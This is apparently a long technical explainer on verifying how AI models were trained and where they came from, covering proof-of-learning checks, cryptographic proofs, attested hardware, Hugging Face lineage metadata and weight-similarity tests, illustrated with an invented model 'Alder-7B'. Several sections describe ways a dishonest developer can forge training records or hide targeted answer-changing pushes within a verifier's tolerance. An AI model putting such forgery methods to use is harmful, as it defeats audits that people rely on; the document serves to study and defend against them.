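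| Cryptographic proof | The proof, the training procedure, and short values that fix the data and weights | The cryptography | 13 billion parameters, for single steps of adapter training |
| Attested hardware | A report signed by the chip, and the training program | The chip's maker | No clear record |

### Why an honest repeat gives different weights

Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

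A GPU splits each large sum among thousands of parallel threads. Different types of GPU split the work differently, so they add the numbers in different orders. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got identical weights every time on one type of GPU when they fixed the software version and random seed and used deterministic settings. With the same precautions, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced three different models.

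The differences grow because each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured this on ResNet-20, a small image classifier. They repeated its training with the same starting weights and the same batches, then compared the difference with the distance between two independently trained models. After a single step, the difference was about 0.1% of that distance. After the whole run it was 96%, so the repeat was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. Deterministic settings reduced this to 57%, but they slowed training and didn't help with a larger model, ResNet-50.

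### Re-running segments

Because the differences start small, a verifier can still check short stretches of training. Jia and colleagues call their method proof-of-learning:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals. It also records the settings and which examples went into each batch, with hashes of the examples.
2. It signs the record and publishes it in encrypted form, so that it can't change the record later.
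3. The verifier chooses some segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next, and obtains the data for them.
4. It re-runs each segment from the first checkpoint and measures how far its result is from the developer's second checkpoint.
5. It accepts the segment if the distance is within a tolerance. The tolerance has to be larger than the difference between honest repeats but much smaller than the distance between unrelated models.

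Alder-7B's 140 checkpoints would take up 1.96 TB. Many training methods also keep running averages for every weight, and the developer has to save these too, or nobody can resume training from a checkpoint.

Jia and colleagues had the verifier check the largest changes in the weights, reasoning that forgeries tend to involve big jumps. But a forger who knows this rule can try to keep the false steps small. Choosing segments at random is safer, as long as the draw happens after the developer has committed to the record. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, suggest basing the draw on a number that doesn't exist until then, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.

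If a share *s* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. With 5% false segments and 45 checks, this is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 90%. But if only one segment in a run of 1,000 is false, the chance of finding it with 45 checks is 45/1,000, or 4.5%. A 90% chance would require checking 900 segments, which takes almost as much computation as repeating the whole run. In the earlier example of the clinic's licence fee, lying was profitable unless the chance of discovery was above 5%, so 45 checks wouldn't be enough to deter someone from falsifying a single segment.

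The computing power needed for checking depends on how many segments there are. Checking 45 out of 1,000 equal segments takes 4.5% of the original computing power, while checking 45 of Alder-7B's 140 takes 32%. More frequent checkpoints reduce the computation needed for each check but require more storage.

### How a forger can use the tolerance

The formula assumes that the verifier recognises a false segment when re-running it. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. They acted as a dishonest training company that adds a small push towards a wrong answer of its choice, making the push as large as the verifier's tolerance allowed.

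| Steps in each segment | Attacks that succeeded against a distance check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 400 | 31% |
| 2,000 | 100% |

In longer segments, honest runs drift further apart, so the verifier has to allow a larger tolerance, and an attacker can make larger changes without being detected. Ordinary benchmarks don't help detect the attack. In another test, it changed all ten targeted answers while the model's overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points.

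Su and colleagues' own method compares gradients, the weight changes computed from a batch of data, instead of the weights themselves. It also measures how the differences are distributed across the gradient, since a single total can hide a large change to a few numbers. They set the limits for acceptable differences by measuring honest runs on ten types of GPU. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, even with segments of 2,000 steps.

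Tight limits can also cause false alarms for honest developers. In the worst of Su and colleagues' initial tests, 0.433% of honest steps exceeded the limits. At that rate, an honest developer facing 45 checks would have an 18% chance of failing at least one, if false alarms were independent. For actual use, Su and colleagues made the limits three times looser. False alarms then stayed at or below 0.1% in most tests, although limits set on one dataset rejected 1.1% of the honest segments from another.

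Su and colleagues estimate that having a committee of five verifiers re-run 5% of a million-step training job would add 14.3% to the computation. This is promising for fine-tuning, but most of the tests trained only about 25 million of the model's parameters. The method also doesn't cover tampering with the running averages saved alongside the weights.

### Recording the rounding

Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a tolerance. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the output of each layer to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs usually affect only the last few digits, so the rounding erases them. But values near a rounding boundary can still round differently. If one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, for example, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor follows the log whenever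 a value is close to a boundary.

Now an honest repeat of the training gives exactly the same weights, so the auditor can compare hashes. If the final hashes differ, the two sides search for the first checkpoint on which they disagree, halving the range each time. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then has to re-run only the segment that ends at that checkpoint to see who is right.

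The method worked for training ResNet-50 and for fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. It made training 1.2 to 1.4 times slower for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times slower for the auditor. The log's size is a larger obstacle. Each GPT-2 step of 512 tokens added about 20 MB, and at the same rate per token, a log for Alder-7B's trillion tokens would be 39 million GB. The auditor would need almost none of it, because only about 20 corrections were needed per step. Srivastava and colleagues hope to predict which values the auditor will need and log only those.

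A dishonest trainer could also log false rounding choices. This would let the trainer choose among slightly different models, but all of them would still come from the agreed data and settings. Srivastava and colleagues think this leaves too little freedom to plant a particular hidden behaviour, though they call for more research on it.

A newer system avoids the problem by repeating steps on the developer's own hardware during training. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a program signs a record of every update and repeats a random 1% of the updates, so the developer doesn't have to keep a long series of checkpoints. Training a model with 2.02 billion parameters took at most 19% longer with this system. The program has a 1% chance of repeating any particular false update, but if there are 230 false updates, it has about a 90% chance of catching at least one.

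The checking program is vulnerable because it runs on a machine that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. A regulator that doesn't accept this assumption would have to re-run the steps itself.

### Forged records and statistical checks

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a training record would take at least as much computing power as honest training. Several later papers found cheaper ways, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). Choi and colleagues describe these attacks:

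- **Convenient starting weights.** The forger starts the record close to the finished model and passes the weights off as random.
- **Manipulated data.** The forger alters or reorders the examples so that each step moves towards the finished model.
- **Glued runs.** The forger joins the beginning of one training run to the end of another, which may have used undeclared data.
- **Invented checkpoints.** The forger fills the gap between two runs with weighted averages of their checkpoints.

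Some of these attacks work because more than one record can fit the same weights. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a log as valid if the verifier can reproduce each recorded step within the tolerance. A forger can write a log that meets this condition for a training run that never took place.

Choi and colleagues address this by having the developer hash the whole dataset and derive a random seed from the result. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one document changes the seed, and therefore the weights and the order, so a forger can't tailor the documents to the starting weights.

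A method called proof-of-training-data combines this with a statistical test. The test works because a model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. Suppose that at checkpoint 60, Alder-7B's average prediction error is 2.90 on text it has never seen and 2.84 on the documents from segment 60, a gap of 0.06. If the gap was only 0.01 at checkpoint 59, the jump is evidence that the developer trained on those documents when it said it did. Averaged checkpoints don't show these jumps.

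The verifier can run this test on every segment with a 1% sample of the documents, using about 1.3% of the computing power used in training. Choi and colleagues tested the attacks on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and found the same memory effect in published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. The verifier needs access to the developer's data and weights, so the researchers suggest doing the verification on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

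The test can't detect extra documents, because the verifier doesn't have them. Large additions can still be detected from their effect on the weights. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more from a different source, the weights changed by an unusual amount, and re-running the segment confirmed the attack. But a small addition, such as a single copyrighted book, could go unnoticed. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model helps to generate its own training data, so the data can't be hashed in advance.

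*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests additional tests, such as whether a model's performance improves with training at the usual rate. But recent results are reasons not to rely on statistics alone. When Su and colleagues applied the memory test to Qwen3-4B, 86% of their attacks succeeded, the same share as with no check. Nguyen and colleagues tested gradient statistics on networks with up to 500,000 parameters and couldn't distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that reused genuine statistics. Re-running random segments caught the fabrications. Statistical tests are therefore most useful for choosing suspicious segments to re-run.

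### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. For training, it works roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes commitments to the data and the starting weights, as for a private dataset.
2. It translates each training step into a long list of equations that hold only if it did the step correctly.
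3. It produces a short proof that it knows data and weights that satisfy all the equations.
4. The verifier checks the proof, usually in seconds or less.

According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), such a proof rules out swapped examples, skipped or reordered updates, and changed settings. A forger would have to break the cryptography. However, the proof doesn't hide the training procedure, since the verifier has to know which calculation it is checking. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that developers often treat the procedure as a trade secret.

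The main problem is how long the proof takes to produce. In 2023 Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. Srivastava and colleagues report that one pass through about 262,000 examples took at least 72 seconds. *zkDL* (2023) introduced proofs for neural networks. A 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for an image model with 10 million parameters.

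Proofs now work for much larger models, though only for small changes to them. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, review a system that proves that adapter training took place on language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove on one data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the clinic had trained an adapter for 3,750 steps, proving the run at this rate would take between 5 and 11 days. That might be acceptable for a medical model, but it is impractical for pretraining, because a thousandfold slowdown would stretch a one-month run to 83 years on the same hardware.

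A proof of training has to cover every intermediate result, which accounts for much of the computing resources it needs. Proving one adapter step on a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, and fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured also replace ordinary decimal arithmetic with whole numbers or fixed decimals. The developer therefore has to plan for the proof before training, or accept that it covers only an approximation of the run.

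A developer can save time by proving only some steps, but this brings back the sampling problem. Another shortcut is to prove something easier. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) calls its method a proof of training, but the method proves that the committed weights reach a claimed score on a set of test texts. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main calculations for one short text take 131 seconds to prove, however long the training lasted. The proof is useful evidence about the finished model, but a forger who got the same weights in another way could produce the same proof.

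### Attested hardware

Some processors can isolate a program from the owner of the machine and sign a report about what they ran. For the clinic, the process would look like this:

1. The chip loads the training program into protected memory and hashes it.
2. The program hashes the data and the starting checkpoint, trains the model, and hashes the result.
3. The chip signs a report of these hashes with a key that its maker has vouched for.
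4. The regulator checks the signature and compares the hashes with those in the clinic's record.

The regulator has to inspect the program, because the chip will sign a report for any program it runs, including one that downloads undeclared data. The regulator doesn't need to see the patients' questions or repeat any training.

NVIDIA's H100 GPU offers this kind of protection but runs somewhat slower when using it. Xia and colleagues describe attested hardware as fast, and because it runs ordinary training code, it should suit much larger models than cryptographic proofs do. However, no one appears to have published the size of the largest model trained this way with a report that outsiders have checked.

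This efficient method requires trusting the chip. Srivastava and colleagues warn that all the guarantees are lost if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU, since the attacker could then sign a report for a run that never took place. In 2026 Su and colleagues still regarded the protection as incomplete, citing recent attacks on AI programs in trusted hardware. A regulator could reduce the risk by also re-running a few random segments of the recorded training, which would expose a false report if those segments were false too.

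### What the starting checkpoint can hide

All four approaches check how one set of weights turned into another. If the clinic provides a valid proof of its fine-tuning run, the regulator knows that training on the questions and answers turned Alder-7B into Alder-Clinic, but not what Alder-7B itself was trained on. If Alder-7B's developer had secretly trained it on pirated books, the clinic's proof would still be valid.

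To close this gap, the record has to go back to the random weights training began with. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust, in which each starting checkpoint needs its own verified record. Each additional record adds another chance of a false alarm. If an honest run passes verification 98% of the time, a chain of three passes about 94% of the time.

The verifier must also check that the initial weights were random. Jia and colleagues use a statistical test to compare them with the distribution the developer says it used. On average, the test detected training after seven steps for ResNet-20 and after one for ResNet-50. But Choi and colleagues point out that a forger can still choose convenient weights that pass such tests. It is safer to recompute the weights from the seed and check that they match.

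Even a complete chain covers only the training, not the history of the data. If Grove contains another language model's outputs, a correct training record won't show this distillation unless the record of the data does.

The chain for Alder-7B is incomplete because its developer never published a record of the pretraining run. If the developer kept the data order, the settings and enough checkpoints, it could still give them to a verifier. Otherwise the regulator can confirm every step of the clinic's work but has only the model card as evidence of the earlier training.

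## Tracing forks, merges and re-uploads

Few developers keep training records that outsiders can check. For most public models, the main evidence of descent is what the uploader wrote on the model's page. Researchers have used these pages to draw family trees of hundreds of thousands of models, but the trees have large gaps.

### How an uploader declares a parent

On Hugging Face, the parent goes in the model card's `base_model` field. The clinic's entry would look like this:

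```
base_model: alder-lab/Alder-7B
base_model_relation: finetune
```

The second line is optional because the site infers the relationship if the uploader leaves it out. The card itself is optional too, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*. The entry gives a name but no commit ID or hash, so a reader can't tell whether the clinic started from release 1.0 or 1.1. The site also doesn't check that the entry is true.

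Some uploaders leave the `base_model` field blank because they don't know about it. In *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, julien-c proposed adding it to a page run by bartowski, who publishes quantised models. Bartowski replied, "I'll have to include that from now on". In August 2024, another owner accepted the same change from davanstrien in *Add base_model metadata*. Both requests came from Hugging Face staff, who can do this for a few active uploaders but not for millions of models.

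Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent. They also reported that over 60% have no documentation at all, which *modelDNA* misquotes as the share with no documented parent. The 60% figure itself looks too high, since Laufer and colleagues found model cards for 67% of models.

The figure may go back to an earlier paper from the same group, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), which had a language model read the cards of about 800,000 models:

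| What the card contains | Models |
|---|---|
| No card | About 290,000 |
| A card with nothing useful about the model's origin | About 180,000 |
| Some useful information about its origin | About 330,000 |

The first two groups together make up about 60%. In the third group, many uploaders named the original base model but not the direct parent. The researchers checked 500 cards by hand and estimated that fewer than half of this group, or about 20% of all models, gave the direct parent. If someone fine-tunes Alder-Clinic but lists only Alder-7B, a search from Alder-7B will find the new model, but a search from the clinic's patient data will miss it.

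### The shape of the family trees

Laufer and colleagues downloaded the metadata of 1.86 million models and linked each model to its declared parent. One resulting tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members. The base model has 18 children, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantised copies. Only two of the fine-tunes have children, but the tree spans five generations.

Many trees are broad and shallow, though a few reach a depth of nearly 40 generations. A very long chain can be one person's experiment. The longest chain in Stalnaker's study of 760,460 models from July 2024, *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, has 40 models. All but the first belong to one user, and their names count down from `command-r-39-layer` to `command-r-1-layer`. Stalnaker thinks each may be an improved version, but the names suggest that the user removed one layer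 at a time.

Chains most often contain three models. In more than 80% of chains, the owner of the last model owned none of the others, so an auditor filling in missing details usually has to ask several people.

### Licences and documentation down the line

Laufer and colleagues found that parent and child had different licences in 15% of 320,065 pairs. Stalnaker found a mismatch in 24% of 274,104 pairs, but in nearly a third of those mismatches the child had no licence information. Without these cases, the figure falls to about 16%.

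The changes tend to go from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, limits how people may use the model and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When a child of a Gemma model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Some licences let people release derivatives on other terms, so not every change is a breach. But if the stranger labels WillowMed "MIT", a hospital that reads only that page won't learn what Alder-7B's licence requires. Stalnaker found that once a licence had disappeared from a chain, later uploaders restored it in only 15.9% of cases.

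A licence can also make descent visible by requiring derived models to use a certain name, as Meta's Llama 3 licence does. But Stalnaker found that only 14.2% of 3,335 models under that licence had names beginning with "llama3". Since 72.6% of the names contained "llama", the true share may be higher if the search missed spellings such as "Llama-3".

Derivatives also have thinner documentation. Laufer and colleagues report that a parent model's card is about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording suggests software wrote them. Generated cards may still help with tracing, because training software can fill in the parent's name when an uploader would forget.

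### Filling in missing entries

Horwitz and colleagues fill in a model's missing fields by looking at its siblings. If a child of Alder-7B has no licence listed and most of its siblings have an Apache licence, the method predicts Apache. In their test, it was right 85% of the time, compared with 49% for always choosing the most common licence. Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of the same model usually have more similar metadata than a parent and child do, which helps explain why the method works.

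The sibling method needs a known parent, so it can't help with WillowMed. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) presents SemFin, which avoids this problem by using the model's own configuration file and tags. SemFin predicts five fields from the tags and from which settings are present in the file, ignoring the settings' values. The paper compares SemFin with the sibling method and with a vote among a model's nearest relatives in the tree.

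| Field | SemFin's accuracy | Reported gain, in percentage points | Better rival's accuracy when it gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model was derived | 83.2% | 31.4 | 68.0% |
| Task | 91.3% | 22.8 | 82.1% |
| Licence | 74.2% | 19.8 | 67.6% |
| Model type | 97.7% | 15.8 | 98.2% |
| Software library | 94.5% | 15.3 | 95.0% |

The reported gains of 15 to 31 points compare SemFin with the weaker rival for each field and count every missing answer as an error. When the rivals did answer, SemFin's advantage was smaller, and it disappeared for model type and library. Its main benefit is that it always gives an answer, while the rivals gave none for 7.5% and 16.6% of the models.

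SemFin also doesn't predict which model is the parent. It might correctly classify WillowMed as a quantised copy, but it wouldn't identify Alder-Clinic as the model copied. If each licence prediction is right 74.2% of the time and the errors are independent, all three licences in a three-model chain are right only 41% of the time. A predicted licence also doesn't give anyone permission to use a model whose owner never chose one.

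HuggingBench, a benchmark built from Hugging Face data, tests whether software can find a model's parent. A method scores 1 if it ranks the right parent first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (Podstawski, 2026) compared the best published method, which learns from the pattern of known links between models, with a simple program that lists the model names in the text of the model's card in order of appearance.

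| Method | Average score on 2,055 models |
|---|---|
| Known links | 0.549 (0.559 in the original study) |
| Names in the card | 0.542 |
| Names in the card first, then known links | 0.831 |

The benchmark therefore partly measures how well a method finds mentions of a model's parent in text. The high combined score suggests that the two methods often succeed on different models, so an investigator should use both. But every test model had a recorded parent, and people who record the parent are probably also more likely to mention it in the text, so results for undocumented models would probably be worse.

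### Merges and adapters need more than a name

The uploader of a merged model can list several parents but has no standard field for each parent's share. Suppose someone merges Alder-Clinic with Alder-Legal, another fine-tune of Alder-7B. If a weight is 0.12 in Alder-Clinic and 0.18 in Alder-Legal, an equal merge gives 0.15, while a merge with 90% Alder-Clinic gives 0.126. The two merges are different models with identical `base_model` entries. A useful record would give each parent's hash and share, and the merging method. Some merges stack layers from different models instead of averaging their weights, and their records should state which layers came from which parent.

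Every parent of a merge matters in a recall, because a 10% share of the weights doesn't mean a 10% share of the behaviour. Laufer and colleagues kept only the first-listed parent of each merge, which is reasonable for measuring the depth of their trees. But if an auditor did the same and Alder-Legal was listed first, a search starting from the clinic's data would miss the merge.

An adapter has one parent model, but it needs the exact version it was trained on. Suppose an adapter trained on Alder-7B 1.0 subtracts 0.08 from a weight, changing it from 0.50 to 0.42. If that weight is 0.57 in release 1.1, the same adapter changes it to 0.49. The software will probably report no error, because the matrices are still the right size. The adapter's record should therefore include the full commit ID of its base model.

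### Copies as the main source

Many people never download a model from its developer. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed Hugging Face's download logs, counting each user at most once a day per model. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, `lmstudio-community`, a group that repackages other developers' models, often in smaller formats, accounted for 16.4% of downloads. Together with two similar groups, it accounted for over 22%. DeepSeek, the most downloaded original developer, had 9.6%. The most downloaded models also included some with "mirror" or "archive" in their names.

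These copies are popular for good reasons. A 3.5 GB version of Alder-7B fits on many laptops that can't run the 14 GB original, and a mirror keeps a model available if its developer deletes it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 8,164 compressed copies of 3,471 models, or about 2.4 each.

### What a recall of Alder-7B would reach

Suppose the developer finds a serious fault in Alder-7B and wants to warn its users. In this invented example, people have downloaded the model and its derivatives 100,000 times:

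| Source | Downloads | Declared parent | How the developer can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder-7B's own page | 30,000 | None needed | Already known |
| A quantised copy of Alder-7B | 40,000 | Alder-7B | Search declared parents |
| An exact mirror | 15,000 | None | Search for matching file hashes |
| Alder-Clinic | 5,000 | Alder-7B | Search declared parents |
| WillowMed | 10,000 | None | Compare weights |

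A notice on the developer's own page covers 30% of the downloads. Adding the pages found by searching declared parents raises this to 75%, and adding those found by matching hashes raises it to 90%. Neither search finds WillowMed. The share of downloaders who see the notice may be lower, because someone who downloaded the model last month may never visit its page again. The owners of the other pages also have to agree to post the notice, unless Hugging Face does it for them.

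WillowMed lost most of its links to Alder-Clinic when the stranger uploaded it. It has a new name and commit history, and quantisation changed the hashes and made the clinic's signature unusable. The configuration file may still name the original model. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce the file for `rockchatbot`, where `_name_or_path` is still set to `microsoft/DialoGPT-small`, presumably the model its maker started from. SemFin does not use this value because it discards the values of settings. The setting is worth checking in an investigation, although a careful uploader would delete it.

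### Omissions, errors and false claims

Errors are harder to notice than blank fields. Stalnaker found 16,477 references to a parent without its owner's name, which can be ambiguous because models can share a name. For example, 39 other models had the same name as the well-known `roberta-base`. Stalnaker could not match another 2,501 references to any model, and 675 models were listed as their own parent. A model runs just as well with the wrong parent on its card. Stalnaker explains that ordinary software, by contrast, often won't run if its list of dependencies is wrong, so someone fixes the list.

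A false claim is deliberate. The stranger could name a famous model as WillowMed's parent to attract downloads, or name a permissively licensed model to hide the terms of Alder-7B's licence. The studies of family trees can't show how common this is, because they generally accept a declared parent as true if that model exists.

Hugging Face could prevent many omissions and errors by adding checks at upload:

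- **Require an answer.** The uploader would name the parents, state that the model has none, or choose "unknown".
- **Check the name.** The site would reject a model that is its own ancestor, and ask which `roberta-base` the uploader means.
- **Store a permanent link.** Every model already has an internal ID that survives a change of name. The site could save this ID with the parent's commit ID.
- **Look for copies.** The site could compare file hashes with those of existing models and suggest a parent when they match.
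- **Ask for missing details.** Merges would need shares, and adapters an exact base version. Software like SemFin could suggest other entries for the uploader to confirm.

Requiring uploaders to fill in a parent field would probably leave far fewer blanks, though some answers would be careless. Maven Central's signing requirement had a similar result. It led to signatures on 97% of packages, but more than a quarter of those signatures weren't valid. Horwitz and colleagues think that forcing people to document their models is "doomed to fail", which is too pessimistic for a single field. They are right that new rules wouldn't help with the millions of models already online, though the site could run the hash comparison on those too.

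Format checks won't catch every careless answer. In three of HuggingBench's four graphs of extra information, Podstawski found facts attached to the wrong models and datasets, even though every set of files had passed 34 checks of its identifiers. Comparing the names in different files exposed the mistake. Likewise, if the stranger names a real model that isn't WillowMed's parent, the entry will pass unless the site also compares the weights.

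## Testing parentage from weights and outputs

Alder-7B's developer suspects that WillowMed comes from its model. Whoever released WillowMed named no parent, and the hashes don't match. But quantisation only rounds the weights, so if WillowMed does come from Alder-7B, the two models' weights should still be similar. A lineage test measures this similarity and estimates how often unrelated models would look as similar by chance.

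### What counts as unrelated

The null hypothesis is that the two models are unrelated. The p-value is the probability of finding at least this much similarity if that hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.001 means that one in a thousand unrelated pairs would look at least this similar. The probability of copying also depends on how common copying is, so a p-value of 0.001 doesn't mean that copying is 99.9% certain.

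*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if their training began from separate sets of random weights. Such models are independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other. If a test rejects independence, the models share ancestry, but either could be the parent or both could come from a third model.

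The test works because training doesn't erase the effects of a model's initial weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and before training only their random weights distinguish unit 17 from unit 900. Those weights influence what each unit learns to respond to, so two developers who train on identical data but start from different random weights end up with different arrangements of units. Fine-tuning mostly preserves the existing arrangement, so unit 17 of Alder-Clinic responds to roughly the same things as unit 17 of Alder-7B.

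### Comparing a model with shuffled copies

Zhu and colleagues' simplest test uses this ordering:

1. Measure the distance between the weights of the suspect and those of Alder-7B.
2. Shuffle Alder-7B's hidden units, together with their connections, so that the copy still computes the same thing. Measure the distance from the suspect again.
3. Repeat the second step until there are *T* shuffled copies.
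4. Calculate *p* = (1 + number of copies at least as close as the original) / (*T* + 1).

With 99 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/100. The p-value is exact because every ordering of the units was equally likely before training, and ordinary training methods treat all units alike. If the suspect is independent, the original has a 1% chance of being the closest of the 100. This holds whatever data either model was trained on, and the developer doesn't have to trust anything the stranger says about WillowMed.

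A faster version pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairs have the same positions. For *h* units, where *dᵢ* is the difference in position between unit *i* and its partner, the rank correlation is:

```
r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))
```

*r* is 1 if every unit pairs with its counterpart and close to 0 if the models are independent. Each layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 of these units, so even *r* = 0.1 would have a p-value below 10⁻²⁴.

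Fisher's method then combines the layers' p-values by adding up −2 ln *p* for each layer. If each of the 32 layers had an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 1 in 60 million.

Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on all 210 pairs from 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 but had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2 itself. The researchers also trained two models on the same data with different starting weights and data order. The tests did not flag them as related, even though the models were otherwise nearly identical.

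Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, had a p-value against Llama 2 70B below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for the software to represent. Two other models with the same architecture had p-values of 0.571 and 0.539. Miqu and Llama 2 therefore share ancestry, but only their release history shows that Miqu is the descendant.

### Centred residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare how each block of a model transforms its input. One matrix, W_in, carries the input to the hidden units and another, W_out, carries the result back. The score is calculated like this:

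```
M = W_out · W_in
R = M − (tr(M) / d) · I
φ = R / ‖R‖
score(A, B) = average over blocks of φ(A) · φ(B)
```

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, *d* is the number of rows, I is the identity matrix, and ‖R‖ is the overall size of R. If M has −0.5 and −0.3 on its diagonal, their average is −0.4, and subtracting it leaves −0.1 and 0.1. This step, called centring, is necessary because training gives unrelated models similar diagonals. In tests on small GPT-2 models, centring reduced the average similarity of unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

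Three descendants of Llama 2 7B scored 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training than the other two, scored lowest. None of seven independent models scored above 0.0004.

Even this large gap doesn't give a small p-value. Thakur and Khoury call a suspect related if it scores higher than all *n* independent reference models. If the suspect is independent too, each of the *n* + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score, so the p-value can't fall below 1/(*n* + 1). With seven reference models, the minimum is 1/8, or 0.125. Getting a p-value of 0.01 would take 99 reference models.

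For most architectures, fewer than 99 independently trained models exist. Adding fine-tunes of the same model wouldn't help, because they share one random initialization and count as roughly one reference. A score of 0.336 against a background of 0.0004 is still strong evidence, but to turn it into a smaller p-value, the tester has to make an assumption about how often unrelated models get unusually high scores. Shuffled copies avoid the shortage of reference models because the tester can easily make more.

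### A fingerprint from part of the file

A fingerprint in this context is a compact set of measurements for comparing models. *modelDNA*, released in July 2026, makes one by reading 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of downloading the full 15 GB. From each large matrix it samples, it takes 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers. The positions depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so the tool reads the same positions in any two models with the same shape. It then calculates the cosine similarity of the two samples, *x* and *y*:

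```
cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² · √Σyᵢ²)
```

A copy scores 1 for similarity to its parent, and an unrelated model scores close to 0. In one test, the tool read 149 MB of a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B and gave it a score of 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. WillowMed is also a 4-bit copy, so it should score far above unrelated models when compared with Alder-7B.

The tool compares three other signals: how much the weights vary in each layer, the model's small vectors, and the singular values of some matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. It combines all four signals into a probability of shared lineage and reports a match at 0.90 or above. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it labels the evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

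In the main benchmark, *modelDNA* found the right parent among eight candidates for all 13 derivatives. The lowest score for a derivative was 0.943, above the 0.90 threshold, and the highest among 107 unrelated pairs was 0.660.

This is a good result, but the test was small. A tool with a true false alarm rate of 2.8% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 107 pairs, and a tool that detects only 79% of derivatives would have about a 5% chance of finding all 13. The real uncertainty is larger because the same models appear in many of the pairs.

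The benchmark excludes SOLAR-10.7B, which has a documented parent. SOLAR's developer expanded the model from 32 layers to 48, and the tool reported no match, so a "no match" result does not prove that a model is independent.

For WillowMed, the tool could have trouble distinguishing a quantised copy from a light fine-tune, because 4-bit rounding changes the weights by a similar amount. The tool's database contains only 37 foundation models, so an investigator would have to supply Alder-Clinic to test whether WillowMed came from the clinic's version.

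### Recovering the recipe of a merge

The same samples can show how much each parent contributed to a merge. If *y* is the merged model's sample and the *x*s are the parents' samples, *modelDNA* looks for shares that satisfy:

```
y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₖxₖ
α₁ + α₂ + … + αₖ = 1
```

In the earlier example, a weight was 0.12 in Alder-Clinic, 0.18 in Alder-Legal and 0.126 in their merge. Alder-Clinic's share is (0.18 − 0.126) / (0.18 − 0.12) = 0.9. Real merges involve rounding and other noise, so the tool uses about 500,000 weights and chooses the shares that minimize the total squared error.

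The requirement that the shares add up to 1 is essential. Merge parents are usually fine-tunes of the same base model, with similarities of 0.99 or more, so an unconstrained fit can hardly distinguish them. With the constraint, the tool can subtract one model, *x₀*, from all the others:

```
y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …
```

Only the changes made by fine-tuning remain. Different fine-tuning runs usually change the weights in very different directions, so their shares are easy to separate.

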